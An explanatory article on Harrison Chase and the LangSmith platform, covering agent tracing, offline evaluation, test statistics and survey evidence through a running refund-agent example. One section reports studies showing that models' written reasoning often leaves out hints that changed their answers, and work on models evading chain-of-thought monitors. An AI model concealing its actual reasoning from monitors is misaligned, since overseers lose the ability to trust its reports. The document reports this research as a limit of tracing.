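# Harrison Chase on agent evaluation, tracing and the LangSmith platform

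## Who is Harrison Chase, and what problem is LangSmith meant to solve?

LangSmith is a commercial platform for recording, testing and monitoring software built on language models such as Claude and GPT. LangChain, a company in San Francisco, opened it to its first users in July 2023. Harrison Chase, the company's co-founder and chief executive, believes that developers can get such software working in a demonstration very quickly but then have great trouble making it good enough for customers, because nobody can tell from the code what it will do.

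Chase came to the problem through his work testing machine-learning models. According to Yuan's *LangChain*, a company profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, he graduated from Harvard in 2017, worked as a machine-learning engineer at Kensho Technologies, and joined Robust Intelligence in 2019, where he tested and validated models until the end of 2022. At a hackathon there, he built a bot that answered questions from the company's internal documents and chats, and the bot grew into an open-source tool.

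Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, recalled going to meetups in the autumn of 2022 and seeing people build with language models in the same few ways. He put those patterns into langchain, a Python package of perhaps 800 lines, and released it that October with no company or grand plan behind it. ChatGPT came out a month later, and many developers adopted the package to connect a model to their own data. In February 2023, Chase and Ankush Gola, a former colleague from Robust Intelligence, founded LangChain as a company.

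### A support agent that issues refunds

Much of what people now build with these tools is called an agent, a program in which a language model decides which steps to take, usually by calling tools in a loop. In the Sequoia Capital talk *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, Chase described an agent as a harness that orchestrates a model and some context. The context is the text the model receives. The harness is everything around the model: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and permission checks.

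For example, an online shop has a support agent with two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes that the headphones in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for a refund.

1. The harness assembles the context: the shop's instructions, including a rule that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, a description of the two tools, and the customer's message.
2. The model outputs a request to look up order 1182. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context: headphones at $60, a cable at $15, delivered nine days ago.
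3. The model outputs a request to refund $60. The harness checks that the agent may refund that much, and makes the payment.
4. The model outputs a reply to the customer, the harness sends it, and the loop ends.

The same code may produce a different result when it runs again on the same message. The model might request $75, the price of the whole order, or skip the lookup, or ask for a photograph first. This non-determinism arises largely because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks among them at random. Each output becomes part of the context for the next, so small differences affect later steps. If each of the three model outputs above had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the agent would get the whole job right in about 73% of runs (0.9³).

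One good run is enough for a demonstration, but it is weak evidence that the agent will handle the same request properly every time, as the shop needs it to. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from an older benchmark, τ-bench, on which agents that completed 60% of tasks in a single run could show only 25% consistency over repeated runs. Newer models score higher, but the gap between the two measures remains.

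### From prototype to production

LangChain's team built LangSmith to help developers turn prototypes into production applications. According to LangChain's *Announcing LangSmith* (2023), the main obstacle in late 2022 was getting a simple prototype to work at all. By July 2023, a developer could do that in about five lines of LangChain code, and the hard part had become getting from prototype to production. The team wrote that an application with a success rate of about 30% will do for a demonstration on Twitter but falls far short of what real use requires. They gave no measurement to support the 30% figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's rough impression.

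The post lists nine difficulties that developers kept reporting and that the team had run into itself. Suppose the refund agent has just paid out $75 when it owed $60. The developer may not know exactly what text reached the model, since the harness filled in templates first, what the model returned before other code processed it, or the order of the model and tool calls. Three more difficulties are counting tokens (the units of text by which providers charge), managing the bill, and finding out why a reply was slow. The developer also lacks a good set of example requests to test on and a good measure of success, and does not know how customers are using the agent. The team acknowledged that ordinary software has the same problems, but engineers have long had tools for those, and LangSmith was meant to be the equivalent for language models.

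Chase later gave a narrower account, writing in 2025 that model calls kept going wrong "largely because they had the wrong context", so developers needed to see the context and then test whether changing it had helped. He also stressed that the company kept LangSmith separate from the langchain package so that teams using other frameworks, or none, could buy it.

### Growth, and who profits from it

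LangSmith left closed beta in February 2024. In *Announcing the General Availability of LangSmith and Our Series A*, Gola (2024) reported more than 80,000 sign-ups, 5,000 monthly active teams and 40 million recorded executions in January. The post also announced a $25 million investment led by Sequoia Capital. In October 2025 LangChain raised another $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. LangChain (2025) repeated the 2023 diagnosis almost unchanged but applied it to agents, which it called "easy to prototype but hard to ship to production". It said that monthly recorded executions had grown twelvefold in a year and that 35% of the Fortune 500 used its services. The company also extended LangSmith from observing and testing agents to deploying them.

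In its latest round, in November 2026, LangChain raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $460 million. The round was led by Alphabet's fund CapitalG. According to the company's newest figure, reported by Dina (2026) in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith.

All of these usage figures come from LangChain, which changed the unit each time, from sign-ups and teams to a growth multiple and then to organisations. The figures therefore cannot be combined into a growth curve. They show that many developers want the product, but they do not measure whether those developers' agents became more reliable.

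Chase has a strong commercial reason to conclude that failing agents lack recording and testing, because his company sells tools for both. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the langchain package is free and that the company earns its revenue from LangSmith. At the time of its 2025 funding round, LangChain was not profitable and would not disclose its finances, according to *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (Goldman, 2025). This doesn't make his diagnosis wrong, and he sees more failing agents than most people do.

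### Survey evidence on the bottleneck

LangChain collected 1,340 survey responses for its *State of Agent Engineering* between 18 November and 2 December 2025. It describes the survey as public but does not say where it was advertised. About 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% in organisations of fewer than 100 people, so the sample leans heavily towards small technology firms, and quite possibly towards people who already follow LangChain.

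Quality was the most common barrier to production, named by 32% of respondents. LangChain defines quality broadly, to include accuracy, relevance, consistency, tone and adherence to company policy. Slow responses came second at 20%, though security was second in organisations with more than 2,000 employees. The ranking fits the 2023 claim, but the size of the share fits it less well, since about two-thirds of respondents picked something other than quality and 57% said they already had agents in production.

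| Practice | All respondents | With agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Tests on a stored set of examples | 52.4% | not given |
| Scoring of live use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Observability here means the ability to find out what a running system did from the records it leaves. Nearly all respondents with an agent in production have some observability, but quality was still the biggest barrier, as it had been the year before. This may be because records alone do little for quality, or because teams with good records take on harder tasks and so keep running into quality problems. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

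*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a university-led study, provides a check from outside the company. The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. They recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley summit and online course, a developers' meetup and social networks, and found their first interviewees among their own professional contacts. Their main analysis covers the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot.

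Reliability was the leading challenge here too. In the survey, 38% chose "core technical performance" as their top development priority, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category also covers robustness and scalability, so 38% overstates the share for reliability alone. The interviews are more telling, because in seven of the 20 cases the team had too few tests to cover what its agent did and relied on expert reviewers while it built a test set from scratch. Fifteen of the 20 worked without any curated set of tasks and expected outputs. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check results, although only 31 respondents answered that question. LangChain had described a similar problem in 2023, when it said developers lacked a good dataset or a good measure of success.

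However, Pan and colleagues studied only deployed systems, which leaves out the prototypes that never shipped, and the bottleneck claim is mainly about those. The teams that did ship mostly managed it by giving the agent less to do. About 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of work in advance. Under this approach, the refund agent would look up the order and propose $60, and a member of staff would make the payment. This is a simple remedy that requires neither LangSmith nor a better model.

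Other surveys give a less uniform picture. Anthropic and its partner Material questioned more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Organisations named integration with existing systems (46%), data quality (42%) and change management (39%) as challenges. This result deserves the same caution as LangChain's, because Anthropic sells models and none of the three challenges is a complaint about models. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) found that quality ranked above cost among its respondents' concerns when they monitor live systems. Mistakes matter more when agents can write to other systems, for example to issue a refund, and the share of agent builders who allow this rose from 52% to 89% in the same survey.

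On balance, the surveys support a modest version of the claim, that reliability is the most common complaint among people who build agents but far from their only obstacle.

### Were the models simply too weak?

Everything so far could also be explained by poor models, in which case the cure was to wait for better ones. On this view, the developer of the refund agent could have studied records throughout 2023 and still had a model that confused the price of an item with the price of an order. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), a study of leading models on realistic workplace tasks, makes a similar argument. It says that teams impose the restrictions Pan and colleagues documented partly because the models are not yet reliable enough for long independent work.

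Chase concedes much of this. He told VentureBeat in March 2026 that models had for a while been "below the threshold of usefulness" and could not run in a loop. His example was AutoGPT, an open-source agent that was once the fastest-growing project on the code-hosting site GitHub. It had the same basic design as today's best agents, but it faded because the models of its day were not good enough to make that design work. In an interview earlier that year, Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, he said that neither the models nor the harnesses had been good enough at first, and he credited the recent progress to "a combination of both".

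This concession is slightly at odds with his statement that early failures came largely from the wrong context. Both can be true if they concern different software. Most applications in 2023 made one call to a model, or a fixed series of calls, and a missing order record could easily be the only cause of a failure. Agents that chose their own steps needed more capable models than existed at the time. The concession still weakens the 2023 diagnosis, because better debugging tools would not have been enough for the most ambitious applications.

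Holding either the model or the harness fixed and varying the other shows how much each contributes. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of LangChain's investors, Chase cited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for coding agents that lists harness and model separately. He said that scores differ with the harness and that Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its own models, was not at the top. In the refund example, a stronger model would read the order correctly more often, but it could not apply the 30-day rule if the harness had left the rule out of its context.

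There is also evidence against waiting for better models to solve the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that overall reliability improved only minimally over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose faster. Its measure of reliability covers consistent behaviour, stability when conditions change, well-calibrated confidence and limits on the harm from failures. The result dates from February 2026, before the current generation of models, and does not show whether tracing and testing would have improved reliability more.

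Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that switching to a newer one broke the agent, and at least one team kept old models running alongside new ones. If a shop moves its refund agent to a better model, instructions tuned to the old model may produce different refunds, and the shop has to test the agent again to find out.

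## Why does Chase say an agent must be understood from its traces?

Chase (2026) argued on 10 January that developers can learn what ordinary software does from its code but must learn what an agent does from its traces (*In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do*). A trace is the full record of the steps in one execution of an agent, with the input and output of each step. For example, a shop may change only one line of code to move its refund agent to a new model, and the developer can't tell from that line how the agent will handle refunds.

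### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In ordinary software, the code contains the decisions. To find out what happens when a customer submits a form, a developer opens the function that handles the form and reads it.
2. In an agent, the code names a model, lists its tools, supplies instructions and passes messages back and forth. The model decides at run time which tool to call, with what values, and when to stop.
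3. Nobody can usefully read those decisions off the model itself.
4. A trace records what the model received and what it produced at each step.

Conclusion: developers have to learn what an agent does from its traces, so debugging, testing, optimisation and monitoring all have to start there.

Chase left premise 3 out of the post but gave it later that month in his podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, where he said that the truth is technically in the model's billions of parameters, "but you can't really do anything with that".

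As an example of a fault that the code can't reveal, Chase describes an agent that makes the same failing request to another service five times and then gives up. The retry code works as intended, but the model doesn't change its request in response to the error message. The trace shows five identical calls, each with the same failure.

*From Traces to Insights* (Chase, 2026), published ten days after the first post, lists three differences between agents and ordinary software. Agents are non-deterministic. They are also sensitive to small changes in wording, so a customer who writes "one of the headphones is broken" might get a different refund from one who writes "the headphones are broken". Finally, their input is unbounded. A web form limits what a customer can enter, but a message to the refund agent can ask for anything.

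Chase overstates the contrast between agents and other software. A search engine also accepts any text, one wrong character can stop a program from running, and software that does many things at once can give different results on the same input. Non-determinism also matters less than he suggests to the argument, which depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Even if the model always gave the same reply to the same text, the developer still couldn't tell from the code how it would handle a new message.

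His best example, from the podcast, is about context. In an application that makes a single model call, the code determines what goes into the prompt, so the developer knows what the model received. By step 14 of an agent's run, the 13 earlier steps may have added search results, database records and error messages to the context, so the developer may not know from the code alone what text reached the model.

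However, the code shows some things that traces can't. If the harness blocks any refund above $100, the developer can read that rule and know that the agent can't get around it, which no number of traces could establish. A trace also covers only one execution, so the trace of a $60 refund today doesn't show that the agent will refund $60 tomorrow, whereas ordinary code specifies what will happen in cases that haven't come up yet.

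Chase partly accepts this. In the podcast he described the source of truth for agents as a combination of code and traces. That is more accurate than the claim he went back to in February, in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* (Chase, 2026), that an agent's logic is documented "in traces, not code".

### How LangSmith builds a trace

Before LangSmith can record an agent, the developer has to instrument it by adding code that reports each step as it happens. LangChain has already done this for many frameworks and model providers. In a July 2026 freeCodeCamp tutorial, the author set four configuration values outside the program, then asked a small agent four questions. LangSmith recorded four traces, with tool calls, token counts and timings, although the program contained no tracing code. For anything LangChain's integrations don't cover, the developer can put a label called a decorator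 above a function, and LangSmith's library then records that function whenever it runs.

Each recorded step is a run. According to LangChain's documentation, a run stores its inputs and outputs, its start and end times, any error, and the tokens used and their cost. For a model call, the inputs typically include the messages sent to the model.

A run also stores the identifier of its parent (the run that started it) and an identifier for the whole trace. LangSmith can use these to arrange the runs as a tree. The run for the whole agent is at the top, and the model calls and tool calls the agent made are below it. If a tool calls another model, that call is one level further down.

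Each customer message starts a new trace. If the customer writes again the next day to ask where the money is, the developer can give both traces the same thread identifier so that LangSmith groups them as one conversation. LangSmith can also flatten a thread into a list of messages, which LangChain calls a trajectory. Chase told a Sequoia Capital audience that a trajectory is easy to skim but not enough to debug an agent fully.

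Developers who use other companies' frameworks can send their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. Austin Parker, a member of the project's governance committee who works for the monitoring company Honeycomb, says in Heroku's *OTel in the Age of AI* that engineers from several companies merged two older projects so that a business could change monitoring vendors without starting over. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now have built-in OpenTelemetry support. Chase names Clay, Harvey and Vanta as customers that use LangSmith without LangChain's own frameworks.

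OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI is still changing, so Langfuse, an open-source rival to LangSmith, translates incoming records into its own format, according to its *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability*.

Records can also go missing. LangChain warns that LangSmith drops a run that arrives by OpenTelemetry if its parent never arrives, without returning an error, because it has already acknowledged the data. If the shop's website started each trace but reported only to a different monitoring tool, LangSmith would never receive the parent of the refund agent's runs and would drop them. The developer can prevent this by marking the agent's top run as the root, but a developer who didn't know about the problem might conclude that the agent had never run.

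### A refund that went wrong

Suppose the customer with the broken headphones writes to the shop as before, but this time the agent refunds $75 instead of $60. The trace looks like this:

| Run | Parent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund agent | none | Customer's message about order 1182 | Reply confirming a refund |
| 2. Model call | 1 | Shop's instructions, tool descriptions, customer's message | Request to look up order 1182 |
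| 3. Order lookup | 1 | Order 1182 | Headphones $60, cable $15, delivered nine days ago. Note: "Box crushed in transit, treat as total loss" |
| 4. Model call | 1 | Everything in run 2, plus the order and its note | Request to refund $75 |
| 5. Refund | 1 | $75 | Paid |
| 6. Model call | 1 | Everything in run 4, plus the payment result | Reply confirming a refund |

Every run finished without an error, and the customer is unlikely to complain about getting an extra $15. Reading the code wouldn't help, because a warehouse worker typed the note into the order record. The payment log shows $75 and the order database contains the note, but only the trace shows that the model received the note just before it requested $75.

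In ordinary software, a developer can set a breakpoint to pause the program and inspect it. Chase points out that nobody can set a breakpoint inside a model's reasoning. He recommends opening the trace just before an agent's bad decision and loading that exact state into LangSmith's Playground, where the developer can edit a recorded model call and run it again.

Here the developer opens run 4 and adds a line to the instructions: "Refund only the items that the customer reports as damaged." The model now requests $60. The developer copies the new instructions back into the agent, a step LangChain's documentation also describes.

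But the $60 request could be luck. If the old instructions produced the $75 request only half the time, a useless change would seem to work half the time. The developer should run the old and new versions perhaps 20 times each. They should then check that the new line hasn't broken other refunds, which requires a stored set of test cases.

The accuracy of the replay also depends on how accurately the call was recorded. In *Prompt Playground does not support the Responses API*, an undated post on LangChain's forum, a user reported that a call traced from OpenAI's agent framework loaded into the Playground without its instructions and with the conversation history in the wrong form. LangChain may have fixed this since, but it is worth comparing the loaded prompt with the trace before drawing conclusions.

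### What is new about tracing agents?

Engineers were tracing unpredictable systems long before agents existed. A large website may pass one request through dozens of services, any of which can be slow or fail, and OpenTelemetry grew out of tools for following such requests. So the need for traces doesn't by itself show that agents need a new kind of product.

Pat Grady asked Chase about this in Sequoia Capital's 2024 *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*. Chase replied that Datadog, a large monitoring company, was great at monitoring but gave less insight into individual traces. Developers need to inspect those traces, he said, because language models are non-deterministic. He didn't name anything specific that Datadog's product lacked.

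Chase said in a 2026 podcast that people who build agents read traces from the first day because they need to see what has entered the context. With ordinary software, he said, engineers usually turn on tracing once the software is in production and look at the traces when something breaks, since a breakpoint is enough while they are still writing the code.

Agent traces are also bigger. Gola (2026) wrote in *We built SmithDB, the data layer for agent observability* that they contain hundreds of nested steps, some of which stay open for hours. Their inputs and outputs often exceed a megabyte and sometimes reach hundreds of megabytes, according to ZenML's *Building Full-Text Search for Agent Traces with Custom Inverted Index* (2026), which summarises LangChain's account. LangChain built a database, SmithDB, to handle such traces.

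Jaffray, a database engineer who writes about such systems in a newsletter, agreed that the length of agent traces was the most novel problem LangChain faced. He noted that calls between ordinary services generally finish within a couple of seconds, while agents can run for hours. But he found the design of SmithDB's search index fairly traditional.

The established vendors have since moved into the same market. In 2025 Datadog announced a chart of an agent's decision path, arguing, much as Chase would, that agents may act differently on the same input. Datadog also accepts OpenTelemetry traces from agents and offers a playground for editing and rerunning prompts. Any gap Chase saw in 2024 is probably much smaller now.

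Datadog also has an advantage in breadth. If a refund takes 40 seconds because the shop's payment database is overloaded, the agent's trace may show only a slow tool call. A shop that already monitors its databases with Datadog can look for the cause in the same product. On Heroku's podcast, Parker questioned the need for highly specialised observability tools when so much of the value comes from connecting their data with user activity and business records. He wasn't speaking about LangSmith in particular, and his employer competes in this market.

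A team can send the same records to LangSmith and Datadog at once through an OpenTelemetry program called a collector. Chase makes a good case that developers need detailed traces of their agents, but that doesn't mean they need a specialist company to store them.

### Does a trace show why an agent acted?

Chase claims in his January post that traces document what an agent did "and why". If "why" means the information the model had, he is largely right, since the trace of the $75 refund includes the order and the warehouse note. But the trace doesn't show that the note caused the request for $75, because the model might have requested the full price of the order anyway.

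Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can include that text. Run 4 might contain the sentence "The customer is entitled to a refund on this order, which comes to $75." This apparent explanation doesn't mention the note, but the developer can't assume that the note had no effect.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete and still leave out something that changed the answer.

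Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When they made tasks hard enough that the models had to work through them in writing, the models revealed much more of what they were doing. By that standard, written reasoning is likely to be less informative in the refund case, because a model hardly needs to write anything down to pick $75 from an order record.

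Some traces contain no reasoning, as in the freeCodeCamp tutorial, whose author switched it off in the agent. Others contain only a summary of the reasoning, because that is all some model providers pass on.

An experiment is a sounder way to find out why an agent acted than reading its trace. Suppose the developer replays run 4 twenty times as recorded and twenty times with the note deleted. If the model requests $75 in 15 of the first set and one of the second, the note very probably made the difference, whatever reasoning the model wrote. This takes little more work than the replay Chase recommends for fixing prompts.

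### Cost and privacy

Full traces cost money to keep. LangChain's *Pricing* lists a team plan at $39 per user per month, which includes 10,000 traces a month and charges for any beyond that. LangSmith keeps a basic trace for 14 days, and the developer can pay extra to keep it for 180. If a customer disputes a refund after three weeks, the basic trace is already gone. When a developer sets up a new rule to score live traces, LangSmith stores those traces for longer, which raises the bill, unless the developer opts out.

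The refund agent's traces may also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but when a developer copies trace data into a test dataset, LangSmith keeps it indefinitely. The shop therefore has to keep track of those copies itself. LangChain says it doesn't train models on customers' data, and businesses on its most expensive plan can run LangSmith on their own servers.

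A shop can also hide or mask inputs and outputs before they reach LangSmith. LangChain warns that its sample masking rules may miss some personal data. But if the shop hid the whole output of every order lookup to protect addresses, it would also hide the warehouse note, and the developer couldn't connect the note with the $75 refund.

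## How are agents tested before a change is released?

Before releasing the refund agent's new instructions, the developer can test them with offline evaluation, which means running the agent on a stored set of examples, called a dataset, and scoring the results. Chase (2025), in *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Agent Evaluations*, said this is probably what most people mean by "evals".

### Building and using a dataset

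1. Collect examples. The developer writes some by hand and copies others from traces, using a button in LangSmith that adds a recorded input and output to a dataset. The $75 refund is an obvious candidate.
2. Decide what counts as right. This may be a reference answer, such as a refund of $60, or a criterion, such as "the reply states the amount refunded". The recorded output of $75 was wrong, so the developer corrects it before saving the example.
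3. Run the old and new versions on every example, with a copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no money.
4. Score both versions with the same evaluators. An evaluator is a rule, model or person that scores an output. A line of code can check the amount, but a person or a model may have to judge the wording of the reply.
5. Compare the versions case by case, because the totals can hide a refund that used to work.
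6. Keep the examples that failed. They become regression tests, which show whether a later change has brought an old fault back.

Chase (2023) noted in *Evaluation Of LLM Chains and Agents* that teams usually start with an idea and no test data. He suggested generating examples with a language model and adding real ones over time.

Reference answers also need checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. A team that writes 50 test cases in an afternoon will probably make mistakes too.

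### One step, one execution, one conversation

Chase (2026), in *Agent observability powers agent evaluation*, describes tests at three levels, which match LangSmith's runs, traces and threads.

A single-step test checks one decision. The developer restores the state just before the agent requested $75, including the warehouse note, runs the model once and checks that it now requests $60. These tests use little compute and are easy to score with code. They also go out of date when the developer changes the agent's tools or the order of its steps, so Chase generally sees teams write them once the design has settled. He says that about half of agent test suites include them, but gives no source.

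A full-turn test runs the agent from the customer's message to its reply. It can check the path (did the agent look up the order before issuing the refund?), the reply (does it mention $60?) and the resulting state (does the payment log show exactly one refund of $60?). Checking the reply isn't enough, because the agent could tell the customer the refund is $60 but pay $75.

Chase said in his Sequoia Capital talk that Harbor, an open-source program for running such tests, is becoming the industry standard. Each Harbor test has its own isolated environment, a prompt, scripts that score the result, and a known correct solution for checking that the test itself works.

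Datadog's engineers found that testing each tool of their agent, Bits, separately wasn't enough. They had assumed the agent would work if each tool did, but failures often came from interactions between steps, such as when the agent retrieved valid signals from several tools and combined them wrongly.

A multi-turn test covers a whole conversation. Suppose the agent refunds $60 for the headphones, and the next day the customer writes, "The cable doesn't work either." The right refund is now $15, and the agent has to account for the first payment to calculate it. Chase says these tests are the least common, partly because each scripted message assumes a particular reply to the one before. If the agent had asked for a photograph instead of paying, the message about the cable might make no sense. He recommends checking the agent's output after every turn and failing the test early if the conversation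 no longer follows the script.

### Reading the outputs by hand

In its 2023 launch post, LangChain recommended that developers read the new outputs before any automatic scoring. The team admitted this may seem "unsatisfyingly basic", but said many companies liked doing some of the work by hand because it gave them better intuition about how to work with language models.

Reading transcripts can also expose a misleading score. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra tested a newer model on data analysis, and it seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points. Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the result, and the lead began to look doubtful. The newer model tended to add a clause to its database queries that limits how many rows are returned.

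In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a procedure for reading traces. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on what went wrong, then groups the notes by kind of failure and counts each kind. The team uses the counts to decide which tests to write.

People reading an agent's conversations may change their idea of a good answer as they read. In their longer guide, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar describe a support agent that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The team may realise that this frustrates customers only after reading a few conversations. A test written beforehand would have marked those conversations as passes.

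Reading outputs is slow, and a developer who knows which ones came from the new version may judge them more leniently. Hiding the version labels is an easy precaution against this bias.

### Is 43 out of 50 better than 40?

Suppose the old instructions pass 40 of the shop's 50 cases and the new ones pass 43.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 38 | 2 |
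| Old version fails | 5 | 5 |

If the 50 cases are a random sample of customers' requests, the old score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is 80% ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 69% to 91%, so the new score of 86% is well inside it.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem and assumes many independent examples. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, is 67% to 89% here, so the conclusion doesn't change.

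Comparing the totals also ignores that both versions faced the same cases. Only seven cases changed, five for the better and two for the worse. If the new instructions made no real difference, each of the seven would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of five or more improvements would be 29/128, or 23%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles that, so a useless change would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time (p ≈ 0.45). To get below the usual 5% threshold, the new instructions would have had to fix at least six cases and break none (p ≈ 0.03).

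The change may still be useful, because 50 cases are too few to detect a gain of this size reliably. The developer should look closely at the two broken cases, since the test counts a clumsy sentence and a double payment as equal failures.

Even researchers often skip these calculations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's free program, evalstats, calculates them for small datasets but requires at least 15 examples.

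### Why one run per case is too few

The agent may also pass a case today and fail it tomorrow. If each run independently has a 90% chance of handling a request correctly, all eight of eight runs will be correct only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. The shop should care about pass^k, because a correct refund on the second attempt doesn't undo a wrong payment on the first.

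The 43% figure applies to a single case, and *ReliabilityBench* warns that real runs often aren't independent. Two agents can both average 90% over a whole dataset but behave very differently. One might always pass nine cases out of ten and always fail the tenth, so a randomly chosen case has a 90% chance of passing eight times in a row. The other might pass every case 90% of the time, which lowers that chance to 43%. Running each case only once can't distinguish the first agent, which has a specific fault the developer can look for, from the second, which is unreliable everywhere.

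In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its worst and best runs. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random choices. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

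They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The shop's dataset of 50 cases is a tenth the size of theirs, so its scores would vary about three times as much if each case were equally noisy. By the same formula, confirming the refund agent's six-point gain on the shop's dataset would take about ten runs of each version.

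Newer models may need fewer repeated test runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in software. With a weaker model, Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three passes through the same cases, so a comparison based on one pass could easily pick the wrong agent. With a stronger model, Sol, the share of cases where an agent succeeded on some passes but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which ran 15 models five times on each task, found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

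With repeated runs, the developer can also see which cases became more or less reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with statistical tests that pair the two versions task by task. But more runs don't make the dataset more representative. Ten runs of 50 cases give a better estimate for those 50 cases and no information about requests the dataset leaves out.

### Overfitting to the test set

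If the developer keeps adjusting the instructions until more of the 50 cases pass, the agent may get better at those cases without getting better at refunds, which is called overfitting. This can happen by chance alone, because the best score among 20 equally good versions will usually be higher than the pass rate they would average on new cases.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in software that automatically rewrites an agent's harness. They gave the software 45 coding tasks to learn from, used ten more to choose the best harness, and tested that harness on 34 new tasks. Average success on the new tasks was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting. The researchers noted that a very simple harness is enough for most solvable tasks on this benchmark, which left little room for improvement. A person who understands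 the shop's refund policy might also write changes that generalise better than those found by an automated search.

Teams usually guard against overfitting by setting some cases aside and running them only before a release. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that this can miss overfitting when the reserved cases share a quirk with the rest. For example, if every case in the shop's dataset involves exactly one broken item, an agent told to "refund one item" could pass them all and still refund too little to a customer with two. Adding recent requests from real customers would help expose this.

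*AI Evals* warns that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not testing hard enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate might be more informative. That advice suits tests meant to find weaknesses, but any failure deserves attention in regression tests for faults the team has already fixed.

### Do most failures emerge in production?

Chase wrote in January 2026 that tests catch most correctness problems in ordinary software before release, but that with agents "most failures emerge in production". A week later he called offline evaluation "necessary but not sufficient". He gave no figures, but his main reason was that nobody can anticipate everything customers will write.

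If the claim is about the number of failures, it is almost certainly true. An agent that handles 1,000 messages a day and gets 5% wrong fails 50 times a day, which matches the number of cases in the shop's dataset. A more useful question is how many kinds of failure a good dataset would have missed. Chase has a point here too, because an agent that fails 6% of the time would still pass all 50 randomly chosen cases about once in 20 attempts.

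But where failures emerge also depends on how much the team tested. Only about half of the respondents to LangChain's survey ran tests on stored examples, so the others had little chance of catching failures earlier. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic argues the opposite of Chase, also without figures. It says teams that lack good evaluations get stuck "catching issues only in production", where fixing one failure creates others. Datadog's engineers tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems they were investigating kept changing and the data expired, so they decided they needed an offline system that could replay realistic scenarios.

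Husain and Shankar agree with Chase that real traces are the best place to learn what to test, but they disagree with him about what a team needs first. They advise starting with "error analysis, not infrastructure", which can mean spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs. A shop could do that during a small trial, before most customers use the agent. Chase is right that developers need real requests, but he hasn't shown that offline tests built from those requests would miss most failures.

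### Simulated customers

A team without real conversations can have a language model play the customer. τ-bench does this, and Chase announced open-source tools for this approach in 2025. Unlike a scripted message, a simulated customer can respond if the agent asks for a photograph.

However, simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start than the people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. For example, a simulated customer might give the order number, the item and the fault in one message, while a real one might write "it's broken, I want my money back".

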